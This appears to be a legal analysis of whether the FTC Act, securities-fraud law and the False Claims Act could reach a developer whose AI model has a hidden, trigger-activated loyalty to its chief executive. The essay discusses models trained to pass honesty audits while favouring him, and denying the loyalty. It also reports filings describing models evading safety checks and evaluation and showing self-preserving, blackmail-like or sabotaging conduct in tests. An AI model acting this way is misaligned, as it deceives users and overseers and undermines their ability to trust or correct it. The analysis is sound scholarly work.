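Maureen Ohlhausen (2017), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, distinguishes silence that is deceptive under Section 5 from silence that is unfair. Apart from half-truths, silence is generally deceptive only when it hides that a product is unfit for its ordinary use, as when a dealer sells a normal-looking car that cannot go faster than 35 miles an hour. The FTC has to challenge other omissions as unfair, which requires proving injury, and Ohlhausen warned her colleagues against avoiding that burden by calling an unfair omission deceptive.

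The distinction comes from *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers. According to WSGR Data Advisor's (2017) summary, a seller's silence can be deceptive only if it concerns the "irreducible minimum performance standards" people expect from that class of goods.

A customer might argue that a model with a hidden loyalty falls below this minimum, since an adviser who secretly favours the other side is not fit to advise. The developer would reply that its model debugs code and plans holidays well and goes wrong in very few conversations. The customer's argument seems fairly good for a product sold specifically to help with negotiations, but weak for a general-purpose assistant. So in Version C the FTC would probably need to rely on unfairness.

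### Three products with hidden functions

The FTC has dealt several times with companies whose products did things that buyers didn't know about.

Sears invited visitors to its shopping websites to join an online "community", and paid them $10 to keep a piece of software on their computers for a month. Its invitation email said that the software would "confidentially track your online browsing". According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Sears Holdings Management Corporation* (2009), the software monitored nearly everything people did online, including their bank statements, drug prescription records and library borrowing. Sears had disclosed this, but the description began at about the 75th line of a licence agreement, in a box that showed ten lines at a time.

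The FTC's only specific charge was deception. It alleged that the vague phrase about browsing was misleading without the rest, and did not allege any injury. Sears settled without admitting a violation and paid nothing. The order required the company to stop collecting data through the installed software, destroy what it had collected, and in future describe any tracking on a separate screen before the licence and get people's express consent. The FTC (2009) said in a letter to a New York consumer official that the order "does not create a new standard of disclosure" for internet transactions.

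Vizio's televisions recorded what people watched, second by second, and sent the information to the company, which sold it for audience measurement and advertising. Vizio also installed the recording software remotely on sets people already owned. The closest it came to explaining this was a setting called "Smart Interactivity", which it said "enables program offers and suggestions".

The FTC and New Jersey sued Vizio in February 2017. Two counts in the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable and Monetary Relief* (2017) allege deception, on the grounds that Vizio's description of the setting left out the recording and that most sets had not shown any offers or suggestions for more than two years. Another count alleges that the tracking itself was unfair. The injury in that count is the collection and sharing of sensitive data without consent, and the FTC did not allege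 that any viewer had lost money. Vizio settled for $2.2 million. According to the FTC, the company also had to delete data from before March 2016 and get viewers' express consent for future collection.

People disagreed about this theory of injury at the time. Ohlhausen (2017), in *Concurring Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, supported the count about the omission because evidence showed that people don't expect a television to share information about them. But she noted that the FTC had never before alleged in a complaint that individual viewing habits were sensitive information, and she wanted it to examine more rigorously what counts as substantial injury. Jeff Sovern, writing on a consumer-law blog, thought it obvious that the injury was substantial.

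Lenovo's case is the closest to a hidden loyalty, because its laptops contained software that served someone other than the buyer. From August 2014 the company preinstalled VisualDiscovery, a program made by Superfish. When a shopper's cursor passed over a picture of a product, the program displayed similar products from Superfish's retail partners. To do this on encrypted websites, it placed itself between the browser and every site the user visited, where it could see passwords and medical information. More than 750,000 Americans bought the laptops. Lenovo didn't tell buyers about the program before the sale. Afterwards they saw a single pop-up about finding "visually similar products and best prices", and closing it counted as opting in.

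In the FTC's *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*, Count One alleges deception because the pop-up did not disclose the interception. Count Two alleges unfairness for preinstalling the software without adequate notice or consent, and Count Three alleges unfairness for failing to check its security. The injuries were that browsers stopped warning users about suspicious websites, pages loaded slowly or not at all, and every affected laptop used the same encryption password, which researchers cracked in less than an hour. The FTC did not claim that anyone had been harmed by buying the wrong product.

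The two sitting commissioners disagreed about whether Lenovo's silence about the pop-up ads and slow browsing was also deceptive. Terrell McSweeny argued that it was, in a statement that WRAL TechWire published. Ohlhausen thought that people expect advertising software to be intrusive, and that a merely irritating program was still fit for its purpose.

The FTC's final order requires Lenovo to get users' consent before such software runs, and to maintain a security programme with outside audits for 20 years. The FTC could not fine a first offender, as Next TV's *Lenovo Settles FTC Pop-Up Ad Software Complaint* explained. But Lenovo settled with 32 state attorneys general at the same time, and ITPro's *Lenovo banned from installing bloatware on its laptops after Superfish* puts the payment at $3.5 million.

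These cases show that the FTC will bring unfairness claims over hidden functions, but they are weaker precedents than they look. All three companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the alleged injuries were substantial. All three had also said something the FTC could call a half-truth, so none of the cases involved pure omission, as Version C does.

### Could buyers avoid the loyalty, and does it benefit them?

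A buyer cannot avoid harm from a loyalty she doesn't know about. In its 1980 statement, the FTC acknowledged that buyers could hire experts to test a product first, but said this may be too expensive for individual consumers. Testing might not reveal a hidden loyalty however much she spent, since auditors have missed some of the loyalties researchers have built. The case that the harm was unavoidable would be slightly harder to make for a large firm with its own testing team than for a subscriber, but probably not much harder.

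The developer would also struggle to find a benefit that outweighs the injury. The model's usefulness would not help, because the FTC would be challenging the loyalty, and the model would be just as useful without it. A lower price would be a real benefit if the chief executive subsidised it in return for the loyalty, as advertising can subsidise a laptop, but the subsidy would not explain why the developer had to keep the arrangement secret.

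A better defence is that the remedy would be burdensome. The FTC counts paperwork and reduced incentives to innovate against a finding of unfairness, and a duty to explain every training choice would create plenty of both. But an order that covered only deliberate favouritism towards named people or companies would be far easier to follow.

### Which injuries would count?

The most conventional injury is a worse deal. Suppose that a firm uses the model to negotiate with a company the chief executive owns, and pays $40,000 more than it would have with honest advice, which is more than a trivial harm. It would be hard to show what honest advice would have achieved, since negotiations fail for many reasons and the firm was free to ignore the model. Investigators could run the same negotiation through the model repeatedly, changing only the name of the other company, and measure how the advice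 changed. The results would be much better evidence of the bias than of the firm's loss.

The FTC might be able to act before a dormant loyalty causes any loss, because the statute covers practices that are likely to cause injury. But the developer would call the injury speculative, and the FTC would need some evidence of how often the loyalty activates and how much harm results. In the Lenovo case, engineers could point to a particular flaw on every affected laptop. It would be much harder to point to such a flaw in a model that decides case by case when to help the chief executive.

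Small losses can add up to a substantial injury. If a model nudged shoppers towards the chief executive's products and cost five million subscribers two dollars a year each, the total would be $10 million. This reasoning fits a loyalty that has a small, constant effect. The loyalty in the test case activates only when the stakes are high, so it is more likely to hurt a few users badly, and most subscribers would lose no money.

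The FTC could try to include those subscribers by arguing that the subscription fee was itself the injury, because nobody would have paid it had they known, but that argument is probably too broad. The subscribers received a model that debugs code. If an unwelcome secret were enough to make a purchase injurious, the FTC could treat almost any material omission as unfair, which would erase much of the distinction that Ohlhausen wanted to protect.

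Exposure of data or systems is the injury best supported by past cases. If the model passed a customer's confidential documents to the chief executive, the FTC could rely on Vizio. If the model planted a weakness in a customer's software, the FTC could rely on Lenovo, where the agency alleged injury from the vulnerability as well as from slow browsing. A loyalty activated by a password would closely resemble Lenovo's shared encryption password, since anyone who discovered it might be able to use it against every customer. But the test case involves only biased help, and the FTC could not assume that a model that gives biased advice would also steal files.

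In Vizio, the FTC challenged the tracking as a continuing practice, including on televisions that people had bought before the software existed. A developer that added a loyalty in an update would be in the same position, even if everything it said at the time of sale was true and complete.

### Harm to political life

Section 45(n) requires an injury to consumers. The reporter who investigates the chief executive is a consumer, and she might have a claim if the model's worse help wasted her time or lost her a commission. But the larger loss falls on her readers, who never learn what he did, and most of them may never have used the model. Forethought worries that secretly loyal systems could help somebody seize power, which would harm everyone in the country, but as citizens rather than as consumers.

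The FTC can reach some harms that involve politics. In 2024 Commissioner Melissa Holyoak accepted that a data broker was likely to cause substantial injury by revealing people's visits to places connected with political, medical or religious activities. If a loyal model revealed to the chief executive which customers were organising against him, those customers could make a similar complaint. A general weakening of the press or of elections is a different kind of harm, because it isn't an injury to identifiable people whose private information was exposed.

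The FTC could cite the country's commitment to free elections as supporting evidence, but since 1994 it has also had to show a consumer injury. Even under the broader 1980 approach, the policy had to be clear and established in formal sources such as statutes or court decisions, and no federal statute condemns hidden loyalties. The legal scholar Herrine has proposed reinterpreting substantial injury in terms of domination, which might cover a company's secret power over the people who depend on its products. But he notes that the limit on public policy could be an obstacle, and a court would have to stretch the current test considerably to adopt his reading.

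The FTC would therefore have to build its complaint around overcharged firms or leaked documents, even if its real concern was a threat to the government. It might win and still not remove the threat. In all three earlier cases the FTC required disclosure and consent. Those remedies protect customers who can refuse, but they do much less for citizens when the government is the customer and consents.

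## Could investors or the SEC treat the secret as securities fraud?

Investors can sue over a hidden loyalty without having used the model or showing that it harmed any customer. They would claim that the developer deceived them about something that affected the value of its shares. If the developer in the test case denied the loyalty to investors (Version A), both the investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have a strong case. If it said only that its model works for the user (Version B), or said nothing relevant (Version C), most private suits under the main antifraud rule would probably fail. A developer that had just sold shares to the public would face a greater risk of liability, because a separate statute penalises some kinds of silence in a public offering.

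### What investors and the SEC have to prove

Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits deception in connection with buying or selling securities, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 supplies the detail. Paragraph (b) of the rule covers false statements and half-truths, while paragraphs (a) and (c) cover deceptive schemes and business practices. A private investor has to prove six things:

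- a false statement, a half-truth or a deceptive scheme, concerning a material fact
- scienter
- a connection with the purchase or sale of a security
- reliance on the deception
- an economic loss
- loss causation, meaning that the deception caused the loss, and not (say) a recession or a failed product

The SEC has to prove only the first three, because it enforces the law for the public rather than suing over its own losses. It can also win by showing negligence instead of scienter under parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers offers and sales of securities. That could matter if the chief executive had arranged the loyalty alone and the finance staff had carelessly assured investors that there wasn't one.

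Reliance is easier to prove when the shares trade on a busy exchange. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts have presumed that the market price of such shares reflects what the company says publicly, so anyone who buys at that price relies on those statements indirectly. An investor in a private company doesn't get this presumption and has to show that she herself relied on the statement.

### Would a reasonable investor care?

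In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. This means that disclosing the fact would likely have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court was concerned that too low a standard would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivial information.

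In *Basic*, a manufacturer publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although it was talking to the company that later bought it. Shareholders who sold in the meantime missed the higher price. The Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how probable it is and how much it would matter to the company.

The obvious way to apply this to a hidden loyalty is to treat exposure as the uncertain event. Suppose the developer is worth $100 billion, has a 3% chance of being exposed over the next few years, and would lose 70% of its value if exposed, as customers and agencies cancelled their contracts. The expected loss is 0.03 × 0.7 × $100 billion, or $2.1 billion. That is about 2% of the company's value, below the 5% that accountants often use as a first screen for materiality. But the SEC's staff warned in a 1999 bulletin that smaller misstatements can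 also be material, for example when they conceal an unlawful transaction or increase managers' pay.

This calculation would reward a developer for hiding the loyalty well, which a law against fraud shouldn't do. If careful concealment cut the chance of exposure to 0.1%, the expected loss would be only $70 million, and the secret would look immaterial.

It is probably better to treat the loyalty as an existing fact, because the developer has already trained its model, whereas the merger in *Basic* might never have happened. Under *TSC*, materiality depends on how disclosure would have changed the total mix of information, and disclosing the loyalty to the market would itself expose it. On the numbers above, the shares would lose most of their value that day. Weighing probability against magnitude would still be useful for uncertain consequences, such as whether the model will one day help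 the chief executive commit a crime.

The developer's best reply would be that customers might not mind much, which would make the 70% figure unrealistic. There is little evidence either way. Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions caused an uproar in July 2025, but xAI was a private company then, so there was no public share price to show how investors reacted.

### Silence, half-truths and schemes

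A company does not have to disclose a secret merely because it is highly material. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that pure omissions are not actionable under Rule 10b-5(b). Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur kind that an international shipping rule was about to restrict. Investors alleged that the company never discussed this threat. When Macquarie announced in 2018 that customers were using less of its storage, its shares fell by about 41%.

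The investors argued that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to disclose the problem. The Court held that breaking a duty to disclose is not enough for a private suit under paragraph (b), and that investors have to identify a statement that the silence made misleading. It compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a misleading statement to the child telling them he had dessert.

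Companies with shareholders make many public statements, though, and any of them could be a half-truth. Suppose the developer told investors that its model had passed every outside test for honesty. If the developer had trained the model to behave well in those tests and favour the chief executive elsewhere, the statement would be true but seriously misleading. The Court in *Macquarie* did not decide how closely a statement and an omission must be connected, so judges can still disagree about vaguer cases.

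Scheme liability narrows the gap further. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors text from his boss saying that a client had $10 million in confirmed assets, though he knew the real figure was far lower. Under an earlier decision, only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it, so Lorenzo argued that he had not broken paragraph (b). In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held him liable under paragraphs (a) and (c) for knowingly sending out a falsehood. A chief executive who planted a loyalty and then forwarded an innocent employee's denial to investors would be in much the same position.

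Training the model to deny its loyalty, or to fool the auditors whose reports go to investors, also looks like a deceptive scheme. But private investors might struggle to prove that they relied on the deception. In *Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008), suppliers had helped a cable company fake its revenue through sham transactions. The Supreme Court rejected a suit against the suppliers because investors hadn't known of their conduct and so hadn't relied on it. The AI developer's investors wouldn't have known about the secret training either. The SEC wouldn't have this problem, because it doesn't have to prove reliance. The Court in *Macquarie* left open whether silence alone can be a scheme.

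Silence can be fraud when an insider trades. The Supreme Court explained in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) that officers who know something material about their company must disclose it or not trade its shares. If the chief executive sold his own stock while he knew about the loyalty, he could be liable for insider trading even in Version C.

### Selling shares to the public

Section 11 of the Securities Act applies to the registration statement a company files before it sells shares to the public. Investors can sue if that document contains a false statement of material fact, a half-truth, or an omission of a material fact "required to be stated therein". The Court explained in *Macquarie* that this last ground covers some pure omissions, while Rule 10b-5(b) does not.

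The company is liable under Section 11 even if it acted in good faith, and investors usually don't have to prove reliance. Directors and underwriters can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably, which might be easy if the loyalty was very hard to find. The company doesn't have that defence and can only reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the shares to fall.

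Two or three of the SEC's rules on what a registration statement must contain might cover a hidden loyalty. A company must describe the material factors that make its shares risky. This rule is the most natural basis for a claim, since a secret that would ruin the company if it came out is clearly a risk. The company must also discuss known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect its results. Finally, it must disclose transactions worth more than $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, and a lawyer could try to argue that spending company money to train a model for the chief executive's benefit was one of these.

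Section 11 now covers more of the AI industry than it did a year ago. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It filed publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. SpaceX, which owns Grok's maker, xAI, had set the previous record when it listed in June.

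OpenAI has not gone public, and until it does, Rule 10b-5 covers what it tells investors but Section 11 does not. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), it was trying in early December to raise up to $20 billion privately at a $1.25 trillion valuation, after lowering both targets because investors were less interested than it had hoped. Its president, Greg Brockman, had said in November that he thought it would be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

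Anthropic's listing also illustrates a limit on Section 11. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue only if they bought shares issued under the misleading registration statement. That is easy to prove while no other shares are on the market, which is usually the case for the first months after an offering. But The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that about 3.6 billion existing shares can be sold before the usual restrictions end, and that employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day. An investor who bought on the exchange on the first day might therefore be unable to prove that her shares came from the offering.

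Section 11 also limits damages by measuring a buyer's loss from no higher than the offering price. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50. If someone who bought at $111.50 had a Section 11 claim, they could not recover the first $28.50 per share of any loss.

### What Anthropic has told investors about its models

Nobody appears to have alleged that Claude has a hidden loyalty. Anthropic's filing is useful here as a detailed example of what an AI developer tells investors about the integrity of its models and about who controls the company.

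Anthropic devotes 94 pages of its prospectus to risk factors, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Some come fairly close to the subject of hidden loyalties. The company warns that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, and that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models". It also admits that its models increasingly get around some safety techniques, sometimes by hiding what they are trying to do. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns that flaws copied from one model to the next would be hard to detect or fix. Anthropic also names company insiders among the people who might steal its data.

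Anthropic admits that it cannot fully check its own products. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* quotes an Anthropic draft that Reuters saw in September, which said that models' possible awareness of being evaluated placed "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* quotes a related passage from the public version, which says Anthropic has limited ability to measure how fast its capabilities are advancing, including any acceleration from unreleased models.

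These warnings are mainly about models that go wrong by accident or outsiders who misuse them. If the developer in the test case published the same warnings, its lawyers would say investors knew a model might have concealed objectives. But a company that warns that concealed objectives could arise by accident hasn't disclosed that it installed one on purpose.

Control of the company also bears on materiality. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent and financially disinterested, and says the trust should help ensure managers balance profit against the company's public purpose. The Tech Portal points out that ordinary shareholders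 cannot outvote either group.

At a company with this structure, investors who distrust the chief executive can't remove him, so they depend on the trust and the directors. If the staff prepared board papers and safety reports with a model that secretly favoured him, the check on his power would be weaker than the prospectus implied. That check may not be strong anyway. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Still, investors who bought shares with so little voting power would have good reason to want to know whom the company's models served.

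### Risks that have already happened

A company can mislead investors by warning them that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found a bug that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of Google+ users, and its parent company Alphabet told investors soon afterwards that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed investors to sue over that statement in 2021. In 2023 it allowed a similar suit against Facebook, which had warned that people could misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The SEC had collected $100 million from Facebook in 2019 over much the same warnings.

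The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the case. Other courts have been less receptive. The Sixth Circuit has suggested that investors read risk factors as warnings about the future, not as reports on the present.

Press reports disagree about whether Anthropic's IPO filing says its models have already shown self-preserving behaviour, the kind of detail that would decide a securities fraud case. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company presents self-preserving behaviour and conduct resembling blackmail as concerns about future systems, and does not allege that Claude behaves this way now. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, relying on other reports, says the filing describes some models as having already shown self-preserving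 behaviour. The difference may not matter much in Anthropic's case, because its own research has found models sabotaging code and manipulating information in controlled tests, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes. Investors would therefore find it hard to argue that the company had kept such behaviour from them.

The developer in the test case would have no such excuse. If it warned that "insiders could tamper with the training of our models" after its chief executive had already done so, the Ninth Circuit would probably let investors sue. A general warning that "our models may behave in unintended ways" would be a weaker basis for a suit. The loyalty was intended, so the warning might be accurate and unrelated to the secret.

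### Opinions, promises and puffery

AI companies tend to discuss safety in terms of beliefs and commitments, which are hard to prove false. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the government later sued over some of them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it also said that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer.

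The test-case developer might tell investors, "We believe our models act only in users' interests." That statement would be false if the speaker knew of the loyalty. If the speaker didn't know, it could still mislead if nobody had examined the models for loyalties, because investors would assume someone had. A developer that had run serious tests and missed the loyalty would have a good defence to a claim based on that statement.

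*Omnicare* is much less useful for challenging broader sentiments that no court could find true or false. One example is Anthropic's view, quoted in Business Today, that building trustworthy AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it".

Amodei made a firmer commitment on the day of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduces his message, which said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems "are safe and will remain under human control". Breaking a promise about future conduct is fraud only if the speaker never meant to keep it. Congress gave companies extra protection for forward-looking statements in 1995, but excluded those made in connection with an initial public offering, so the protection might not cover a listing-day message.

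The same pledge would be an awkward basis for a suit over a hidden loyalty, because a model that serves its developer's chief executive is still under human control. Investors would have to argue that readers took the phrase to mean control by the company's proper institutions or by users, not by one person in private. Most readers probably would read it that way, but a judge might consider the wording too loose to support a fraud claim.

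Goldman Sachs told its shareholders that "our clients' interests always come first". In 2010 the SEC accused the bank of selling clients a mortgage investment without disclosing that a hedge fund betting against it had helped to design it. The shares fell, Goldman paid $550 million to settle with the SEC, and its shareholders sued over the slogan and similar statements. In 2021 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic the statements were when deciding whether the statements had affected the share price. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the shareholders could not sue as a class. Goldman's slogan was at least as definite as "works for the user", and the conduct it allegedly concealed was also a secret favour for somebody else.

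### SolarWinds

The closest analogy is a case about cybersecurity at SolarWinds, which sold network-management software to thousands of firms and federal agencies. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia hid a back door in the company's software updates, which customers then installed. After SolarWinds disclosed this in December 2020, its shares fell by about 35% in under three weeks.

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The SEC's case relied heavily on a "Security Statement" on the company's website, in which SolarWinds told customers that it enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to sensitive systems. The SEC alleged that internal messages and presentations showed that the company did neither reliably and that Brown knew this.

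In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He treated the company's blog posts, podcasts and press releases about its commitment to security as puffery, found its risk factors adequate, and rejected the SEC's claims about how it had disclosed the attack. But he allowed the fraud claims based on the Security Statement to continue. SolarWinds had argued that it wrote the statement for customers. The judge replied that investors could also read it on the public website, and that security was central to a company that sold this kind of software.

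All of this would help the SEC in Version A. A denial of hidden loyalties on the developer's website would also be a specific factual claim about something central to the product, and investors could read it. In one respect the SEC's case would be stronger than its case against SolarWinds, because the developer's own chief executive would have arranged what the company denied. SolarWinds was the hackers' victim and had at worst exaggerated its defences.

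*SolarWinds* offers less support for a fraud claim in Version B. "Works for the user" sounds more like the blog posts the judge dismissed than like a statement about passwords, which an employee could quickly check.

The SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds in November 2025, before trial, and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Judge Engelmayer's ruling therefore stands, but it is one trial judge's ruling on whether the SEC had alleged enough, and it does not bind other courts. Private investors had already settled their own suit against the company for $26 million.

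### Private companies and "AI washing"

A developer can commit securities fraud without being listed on a stock exchange. The blood-testing company Theranos never went public, but it raised more than $700 million from private investors, and in 2018 the SEC charged it and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with fraud. Holmes had claimed that the company's small analyser could run a wide range of tests from a few drops of blood. It could run only a few, and Theranos did most of its testing on machines made by other companies. Holmes settled with the SEC, but prosecutors also brought criminal charges, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors and acquitted her of defrauding patients. A separate jury convicted her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of both. Fraud against investors can be easier to prove than fraud against customers, because investors lose large, definite sums after somebody pitches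 to them directly.

Albert Saniger raised more than $42 million for Nate, a shopping app he founded that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. In 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors brought cases against him, alleging that the app's real automation rate was essentially zero and that contract workers overseas were typing in the orders by hand.

Lawyers call cases like this "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 after the SEC said they had claimed to use AI that they weren't using. Later that year the SEC charged the founder of Joonko, a recruitment start-up, with lying about its customers and its technology to raise $21 million. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about a drive-through ordering system that needed human help with most orders.

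In all of these cases the company claimed that its technology did more than it really did. A model with a hidden loyalty works as advertised but also does something that its developer didn't disclose. The law covers both kinds of deception. But the SEC's record suggests that it prefers to pursue simple lies told to raise money, and that it lost interest in pursuing *SolarWinds*, which concerned the hidden condition of a product that customers liked. If a developer falsely denied a hidden loyalty in a pitch to investors, the case would resemble those that the SEC has kept bringing.

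### Investors who profit from the secret

In the AI-washing cases, investors had paid for something that did not exist. Investors in a developer whose model had a hidden loyalty might make large gains, at least for a while. If the model secretly protected the chief executive from regulators, journalists and rivals, the company could grow faster and its shares could rise.

Under *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), a private investor can't recover just because she paid an inflated price. She has to show that the deception caused her loss, which usually means the truth came out and the shares fell. So while the loyalty remains secret, no private investor has a claim under Rule 10b-5, although the SEC doesn't have to wait for a loss.

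Suppose the shares rise from $50 to $100 while the loyalty is secret, then drop to $60 when a newspaper reveals it and stay there. The statute caps damages at the difference between an investor's purchase price and the average price in the 90 days after the truth emerges. An investor who bought at $95 could therefore seek up to $35 a share, while one who bought at $50 would get nothing because her shares are still worth $10 more than she paid. An investor who sold at $100 the day before the article could keep her whole profit unless she knew the secret.

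The deception must also have caused the loss. If the government cancelled its contracts because of the loyalty, investors could argue that the developer had concealed this risk. But if a rival released a better model the same morning, economists for each side would argue about how much of the $40 fall the release caused.

The money in a shareholder suit comes from the company or its insurers, so shareholders who still own the stock largely pay those who sued. None of it goes to the firm that got bad advice in a negotiation or the reporter whose story stalled. If investors had profited from the loyalty at the expense of these users, it would be rather strange to treat the investors as the main victims.

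### Is everything securities fraud?

The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine has long joked that "everything is securities fraud". A company does something bad, such as polluting a river or tolerating harassment, and doesn't tell its shareholders. When the misconduct becomes public, the shares fall, and shareholders sue because the company had said it valued integrity. Critics object that this turns the securities laws into a general law of corporate misconduct that no legislature passed. It also encourages companies to disclose everything they can think of. Few shareholders will read all of Anthropic's risk factors, which run to more than 70,000 words by IBTimes UK's count.

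The Supreme Court has shown some sympathy for this objection. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), minority shareholders complained that a parent company had forced them out at an unfairly low price. The Court held that unfair treatment by those in control is not fraud under Section 10(b) unless someone was deceived, and left other complaints about management mostly to state law. *Macquarie* and the Goldman litigation have narrowed the theory further.

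The objection is quite strong against Version B, because a suit built on "works for the user" would look much like one built on "we value integrity". It is much weaker against Version A, where the developer lied about a particular fact, whether investors asked about it or the developer volunteered it.

A hidden loyalty also differs from most of the examples that the joke relies on. An oil company's pollution can badly damage a river without making the oil any worse. A hidden loyalty is built into the model, so it affects the product that investors are paying for. Customers who learned of it might well stop buying, so investors don't need a far-fetched theory to explain why it matters to them.

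A chief executive who spent company money to make the company's main product serve him personally would probably also have breached his duty of loyalty to the company under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. Shareholders could sue him on the company's behalf even if no one had misled them, and any damages would go to the company.

### Applying the law to Versions A, B and C

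Version A is the strongest case under every theory because the denial was specific and false. The loyalty is very probably material, whether a court considers it directly or weighs the chance of exposure against the damage. If the chief executive made or approved the denial, his knowledge should establish scienter. If only he knew and the finance staff wrote it, the company would argue that his knowledge should not be attributed to it because he was acting for himself, and the court would have to decide. The SEC could still allege negligence, and investors in a public offering could sue under Section 11 without proving anyone's state of mind. Private investors would still have to wait for the shares to fall before suing under Rule 10b-5.

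In Version B, an investor's case depends on the context of the phrase "our model works for the user." On its own, the phrase would probably fail as puffery, as Goldman's slogan more or less did. It would have a better chance in a passage that explained why customers could trust the model with confidential negotiations and cited this trust as a reason to expect growth. The FTC could use a consumer survey to show how people understood a vague claim. A similar survey of investors would help less, because courts expect investors to discount corporate optimism and judges often decide whether a statement is puffery before hearing any evidence.

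Private investors would probably lose a Rule 10b-5(b) suit in Version C, because *Macquarie* requires a misleading statement and the developer made none about whose interests the model served. The SEC could still investigate whether there was a scheme to defraud, or whether the chief executive sold shares while he knew the secret. A developer raising money privately could remain in Version C for years if its investors never asked about hidden loyalties.

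The developer would find it much harder to stay silent about the loyalty in a public offering. It would have to tell investors about its material risks, and it would be liable under Section 11 for leaving out one that the SEC's rules required it to disclose, even if the people who drafted the registration statement had never heard of the loyalty. The developer would argue that the rules require only a general description of risks, not an admission of wrongdoing, and courts haven't decided how the rules apply to a secret like this one. But investors who bought in the offering would have a reasonable case even if the developer had said nothing about whose interests its model served.

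## Does the False Claims Act cover a hidden loyalty in a model sold to the government?

A federal agency that buys a model with a hidden loyalty is better placed than a subscriber or a shareholder, because it can write its own requirements into the contract. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that bills the correct price can still be making a false claim for federal money if it is hiding a serious breach. The Act would very probably cover a developer that denied the loyalty to an agency (Version A of the test case). A developer that kept quiet (Version C) would face more risk than under the FTC Act or Rule 10b-5, although much depends on what its contract required and whether agencies would have stopped paying had they known. Damages could range from a few dollars, because agencies have bought some leading AI models for a dollar or less, to hundreds of millions.

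### What the government has to prove

Liability under 31 U.S.C. § 3729 has four elements:

- a claim, which is a request for federal money or property
- falsity, meaning that the claim is false or fraudulent
- knowledge, which includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge
- materiality, meaning that the falsehood has a natural tendency to influence payment

The government doesn't have to prove that anyone specifically intended to defraud it. A private whistleblower, called a relator, can also sue in the government's name.

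A developer that gives its model to agencies for free makes no claim for payment, so the Act's main provisions don't apply to it, but charging even one dollar is enough for them to apply.

The Act covers anyone who causes another person to make a false claim, so the developer could be liable even if an innocent reseller billed an agency for the test-case model. Agencies often get AI models through resellers or inside other companies' software.

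### When is an invoice false?

The simplest route to liability is express false certification, in which a contractor says it has met a requirement when it hasn't. If an agency asked the developer in Version A to certify that its model had no undisclosed allegiance, and the developer signed, the certification would be false.

Fraudulent inducement covers lies that a contractor tells to win a contract. In *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess* (1943), electrical contractors had rigged their bids for public works. The Supreme Court held that the fraud extended to every later request for payment, even though the contractors had done the work. Similarly, if a developer's proposal falsely denied that its model had hidden loyalties, every invoice under the contract could be a false claim. The government would need to show that the denial helped the developer win the contract, perhaps using notes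 from the officials who compared the bids.

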